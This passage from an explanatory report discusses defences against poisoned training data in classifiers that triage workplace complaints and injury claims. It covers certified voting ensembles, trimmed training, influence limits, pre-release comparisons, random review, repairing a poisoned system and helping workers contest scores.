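Spreading the 40 genuine overtime complaints over 50 parts leaves an average of less than one per part, and about 22 parts would have none. Suppose a model with no matching records uses the employer's overall rate of upheld complaints, 30%, and so votes against escalation. On average, only about 22 of the 50 models would then vote to escalate, so the split alone would probably cause the complaint to fail, the same effect as the 21 fakes.

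If the training data were split into five parts, each model would have about eight matching complaints, six of them upheld, and all five models would vote to escalate. But even with a 5–0 vote, the decision is guaranteed to stay the same only if there are no more than two fakes.

Levine and Feizi found a similar trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification. The last column of the table shows how many training images could be added or removed with the classifier still guaranteed to classify half the test images correctly.

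| Training images | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

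More parts helped with the digits, which are easy to recognise from few examples, but reduced both accuracy and robustness on the harder tasks. Complaint data are more like the harder tasks because their classes probably overlap.

The results were much better when the attacker could change only labels, because all the models could share features learned from the unlabelled images. With 1,000 parts, the classifier of animals and vehicles was 89% accurate and withstood 392 label changes. This version could help against a case handler who records false outcomes, but it does not cover invented complaints, which would also affect the shared features.

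### Later work on certificates

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, use each record in several models. In one test they trained 1,600 models, each still on a fiftieth of the data, and used each record in 32 of them. A false record could thus affect 2% of the votes, as it could with 50 separate parts. But some of those 32 models may already vote for the wrong class, in which case the record cannot take all 32 votes away from the right one. The share of images guaranteed to be classified correctly despite ten poisoned records rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and accuracy without an attack stayed at about 70%, but the test required training 32 times as many models. The largest gain on any of the three datasets was 4.8 percentage points.

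*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both voting methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture is true and each model learns from as few examples as possible. This may leave little room for improvement, though a constant factor could still make a large difference to an employer with 40 relevant records.

The test closest to claims data is by Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*. They trained up to 21 random forests on separate parts of tabular datasets with two classes. Flipping labels at random seriously harmed a single forest, while random changes to features barely affected it. Even the smallest group of forests protected against the flipped labels.

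Anisetti and colleagues did not test attacks on a chosen case, but the vote should help there too. In Alparslan's experiments, one false copy reversed nearly every decision of a single forest. With 21 forests, the copy could change only one vote. Anisetti and colleagues deal records out in turn to keep the parts equal. An employer would have to leave out that step, because an injected record could move others to different parts and break the certificate.

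Recent work questions whether many parts are necessary. The ordinary certificate assumes that a single false record can always change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In the five-part example, each model has six upheld complaints out of eight, so an attacker needs five fakes to change one vote and 15 to change three. The decision therefore withstands 14 fakes, whereas the ordinary certificate guarantees only two. A single classifier trained on all 40 complaints withstands 20 fakes.

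Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found the same effect in image classifiers. They calculated how many label changes each model could withstand, then combined the results. On images of animals and vehicles, a group of models trained on ten parts of the data withstood a median of 219 label changes, while a group trained on 1,000 parts withstood only 173. They also trained a single model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. It was guaranteed to classify almost 80% of the images correctly even after enough label changes that the best group of models could guarantee none.

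These calculations are exact only for idealised, infinitely wide neural networks, and they cover label changes but not injected records. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an exact method published by Sabanayagam and colleagues in 2025 could handle only a few hundred training records. For a simple complaint classifier, an employer can directly calculate how many fake records would reverse a decision, and may find that splitting the training records makes the classifier less robust.

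### Trimmed training

Trimmed training leaves out the records that a model fits worst. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method called TRIM, which fits a model, sets aside the records with the largest errors and fits the model again. It repeats these steps until it has isolated most of the poisoned records.

Researchers tested TRIM, a defence against poisoned training data, on linear models that predict a number, using data on health, loans and house prices. The health models predicted a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Without a defence, the strongest attack changed the predicted dose for three quarters of patients by an average of 93%. Models trained with TRIM had a mean squared error within 1% of that of models trained on clean data.

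The result applies most directly to models that predict costs, such as the part of the federal workers' compensation design that estimates medical bills. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that TRIM gave weaker protection, leaving clearly larger errors with some types of model than training on clean data did. A modified version, iTrim, did better than TRIM almost every time.

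Both studies mainly concern attacks on overall accuracy. Trimming could worsen an attack on one kind of complaint. After 21 fakes, the overtime score is 0.49, so the error is 0.51 for each upheld complaint and 0.49 for each unfounded one, including the fakes. If the algorithm trims overtime complaints, it will remove the genuine upheld ones before any of the fakes. Trimming can also remove the first reports of a new hazard, because the model has not yet learned to predict that investigators will uphold them.

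### Limits on the influence of records

Stronger regularisation limits how far a few records can move a model. In the support vector machines that Mohgaonkar and colleagues studied, one setting caps the weight of each training record. They prove that with a low enough cap, every record gets the same weight whatever its label. The prediction then depends on the labels of all the records, each multiplied by its similarity to the new case, so an attacker has to change the labels of many records similar to that case. They acknowledge that a low cap can reduce accuracy, but report that accuracy remained competitive on their images.

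For a rare type of complaint, regularisation can make a high score easier to lower and a low score harder to raise. Suppose it has the effect of adding 20 imaginary complaints to the overtime pattern, 30% of them upheld, like complaints overall. The score falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and an attacker needs only 13 fakes instead of 21 to bring it below 0.5. With 60 imaginary complaints, the score is 0.48 without any attack. If investigators had instead upheld only 10 of the 40 real complaints, the same 20 imaginary complaints would increase the number of upheld fakes needed to raise the score to 0.5 from 20 to 28.

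Larger minimum leaf sizes, which force a decision tree to keep more records in each group, have a similar effect. If a leaf has 20 records, 15 of them upheld, it would take 11 false copies to reverse its decision, provided that the tree kept the same groups. But if the minimum is 20 and investigators have upheld all five complaints about a new chemical, those five must share a leaf with at least 15 other complaints. If the other 15 were unfounded, the leaf's score is 0.25. These are predictions from how trees work, not test results.

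A source cap limits the total weight of records from one channel, account or workplace. If all 21 fakes came through one form in one week and the cap limited their combined weight to that of five ordinary records, the overtime score would be 30/45, or 0.67. The cap has to apply within each kind of complaint, because a limit of 1% of a 10,000-record archive would admit 100 records from one source, including all the fakes.

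An attacker can get round the cap by using five forms. The cap can also weaken the effect of a genuine cluster of complaints. In the earlier example of a new hotline, 20 well-documented complaints raised the score for a chemical hazard from 0.25 to 0.5. With a cap of five, they would raise it only to 0.33. An employer could therefore apply the cap until someone has read the complaints, then lift it if they are genuine.

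### Tests before release

Total accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning, because the attack in the overtime example lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points. To measure an accuracy of 85% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the employer would need about 127,500 test cases, far more than its whole archive.

A better test uses a fixed set of verified cases and reports the results for each type of complaint. The set must be kept separate from the archive so that new fakes cannot enter it. At 15 minutes per case, verifying 20 cases for each of ten types would take about 50 hours. But if overtime complaints come equally from 25 combinations of site and shift, there is a 44% chance that none of the 20 overtime cases comes from the combination the attacker targeted. Verifying 20 cases for every combination of site, shift and type would take 1,250 hours.

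The employer can check for more patterns of poisoning by scoring the same old cases with the current model and its proposed replacement, then comparing the decisions, which requires no verified labels. Suppose retraining normally changes about 1% of decisions, or 100 in an archive of 10,000. If those 100 include all 40 genuine overtime complaints from one night shift, the cluster will stand out in a list sorted by site, shift and type. The employer should then delay the release until someone has read the new training records that caused the change.

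The comparison should also include a model from a year or more ago. If an attacker adds two fakes a month, each new model differs little from the previous one until the score crosses the threshold, and by then only two of the fakes are new. Comparing the new model with the older one shows the whole shift.

These tests can miss an attack on a single future complaint, because that complaint is not among the old cases. To catch such an attack, the employer can score each incoming complaint with both the current model and an older one, and send the complaint to a person if the models disagree. This works only if the older model learned from records that predate the fakes. For a tabular foundation model, the equivalent is to compare predictions made with an old and a new set of labelled rows.

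### Random review of automatic decisions

Random review can reveal errors that no test case covers. Elder Research proposed a control sample for this purpose in federal injury claims. An employer can do the same by fully investigating a random share of the complaints that its classifier does not escalate.

Suppose the night shift makes 40 overtime complaints a year, 30 of them well founded, and a poisoned classifier escalates none. If the employer investigates 5% of such complaints at random, it has a 79% chance of finding at least one that is well founded. But a single missed complaint looks like an ordinary error. If the employer instead reviewed a quarter of the complaints that come from small sites or are of rare types, it would check about ten of the 40 and probably find seven or eight well founded, which would point to a problem with the classifier.

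Random review also works against triggers. If a case handler uses a trigger to get 20 claims paid automatically, randomly reviewing 5% of claims has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. The handler must not be able to see or influence which claims are selected, and the reviewer should not see the score.

The reviewed cases also provide better labels. Staff should mark complaints that nobody investigated as "not investigated" and leave them out of training.

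### Repairing a poisoned system

Once an organisation suspects poisoning, it can limit further harm and correct past decisions in this order:

1. **Freeze retraining.** Stop new records and label changes from reaching the model. For a tabular foundation model, fix the set of labelled rows.
2. **Restore an earlier version.** Choose one that learned only from records older than the first suspect record, and restore its thresholds and data-processing code too. If no such version exists, send the affected kinds of case to people.
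3. **Retrain without the suspect records.** Keep the records as evidence, and use the log of label changes to restore any flipped labels.
4. **Rescore the affected cases.** Include every case the poisoned model scored, even if its decision seemed plausible, and correct any payment caps that depended on the score.
5. **Reopen wrong decisions.** Investigate the cases again, correct their labels and retrain once more.

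The last step matters because removing the fakes may not be enough. Suppose that while the poisoned classifier was in use, staff closed 21 genuine overtime complaints as unfounded without investigating them. Even after the employer deletes all 21 fakes, the archive still has 30 upheld complaints out of 61, and the score stays at 0.49.

Partition aggregation reduces the retraining needed, because the organisation only has to retrain the models whose parts of the data contained suspect records. If it restores an old model in the meantime, that model will not have been trained on genuine problems that appeared later, so the organisation should send complaints about those problems to an investigator until the new model is ready.

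Reopening a case cannot always undo the harm. Witnesses may have left, and a worker may have missed an appeal deadline. The organisation should tell the people whose cases it mishandled and, where it has the power, extend the deadlines.

### Helping a worker contest a score

A worker who suspects a wrong score usually cannot see the records behind it. Yang, Xu and Yu published a method in 2023 that searches for the few training labels that would reverse a decision if they were changed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such a search could show which past cases to check for errors.

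Because past complaints are confidential, an independent reviewer would have to run the search and read the records. For a denied injury claim, the reviewer might find that a past claim with a strong influence on the score failed only because a doctor's report never arrived. The label "denied" would be accurate but weak evidence of whether that injury happened at work. The worker could ask the insurer to retrain the model without that record and score the new claim again.

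In the overtime example, changing one label from "unfounded" to "upheld" would raise the score from 30/61 to 31/61, or 0.51, and reverse the decision. Relabeling any of the 31 unfounded complaints would have this effect, so the reviewer should read them all, not just the single record a search might return. All 21 fakes have accurate labels, so the reviewer must also check whether each complaint was genuine. In another 2023 paper, Yang, Jain and Wallace asked which training records would have to be removed to reverse a prediction. Here, removing one fake would bring the score to exactly 0.5, which is enough for escalation.

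The search for labels often fails. When Gupta and colleagues tested Yang, Xu and Yu's method on 15 datasets, it found an answer for every case in only two of them. It succeeded for 19% of cases in census income data and for 8% in one set of handwritten digits. A failed search should therefore not be a reason to reject a worker's appeal.

Gupta and colleagues' own method always gives an upper limit on the number of labels that would have to change to reverse a prediction, and took less than two minutes per case on average on an eight-core computer. It also gives a lower limit, which an employer might cite in defence of a decision. In the census data, the lower limit was at least 500 for about 5% of people, but zero for at least half. Even a high limit would not prove a decision right, since investigators may have wrongly rejected hundreds of similar complaints.
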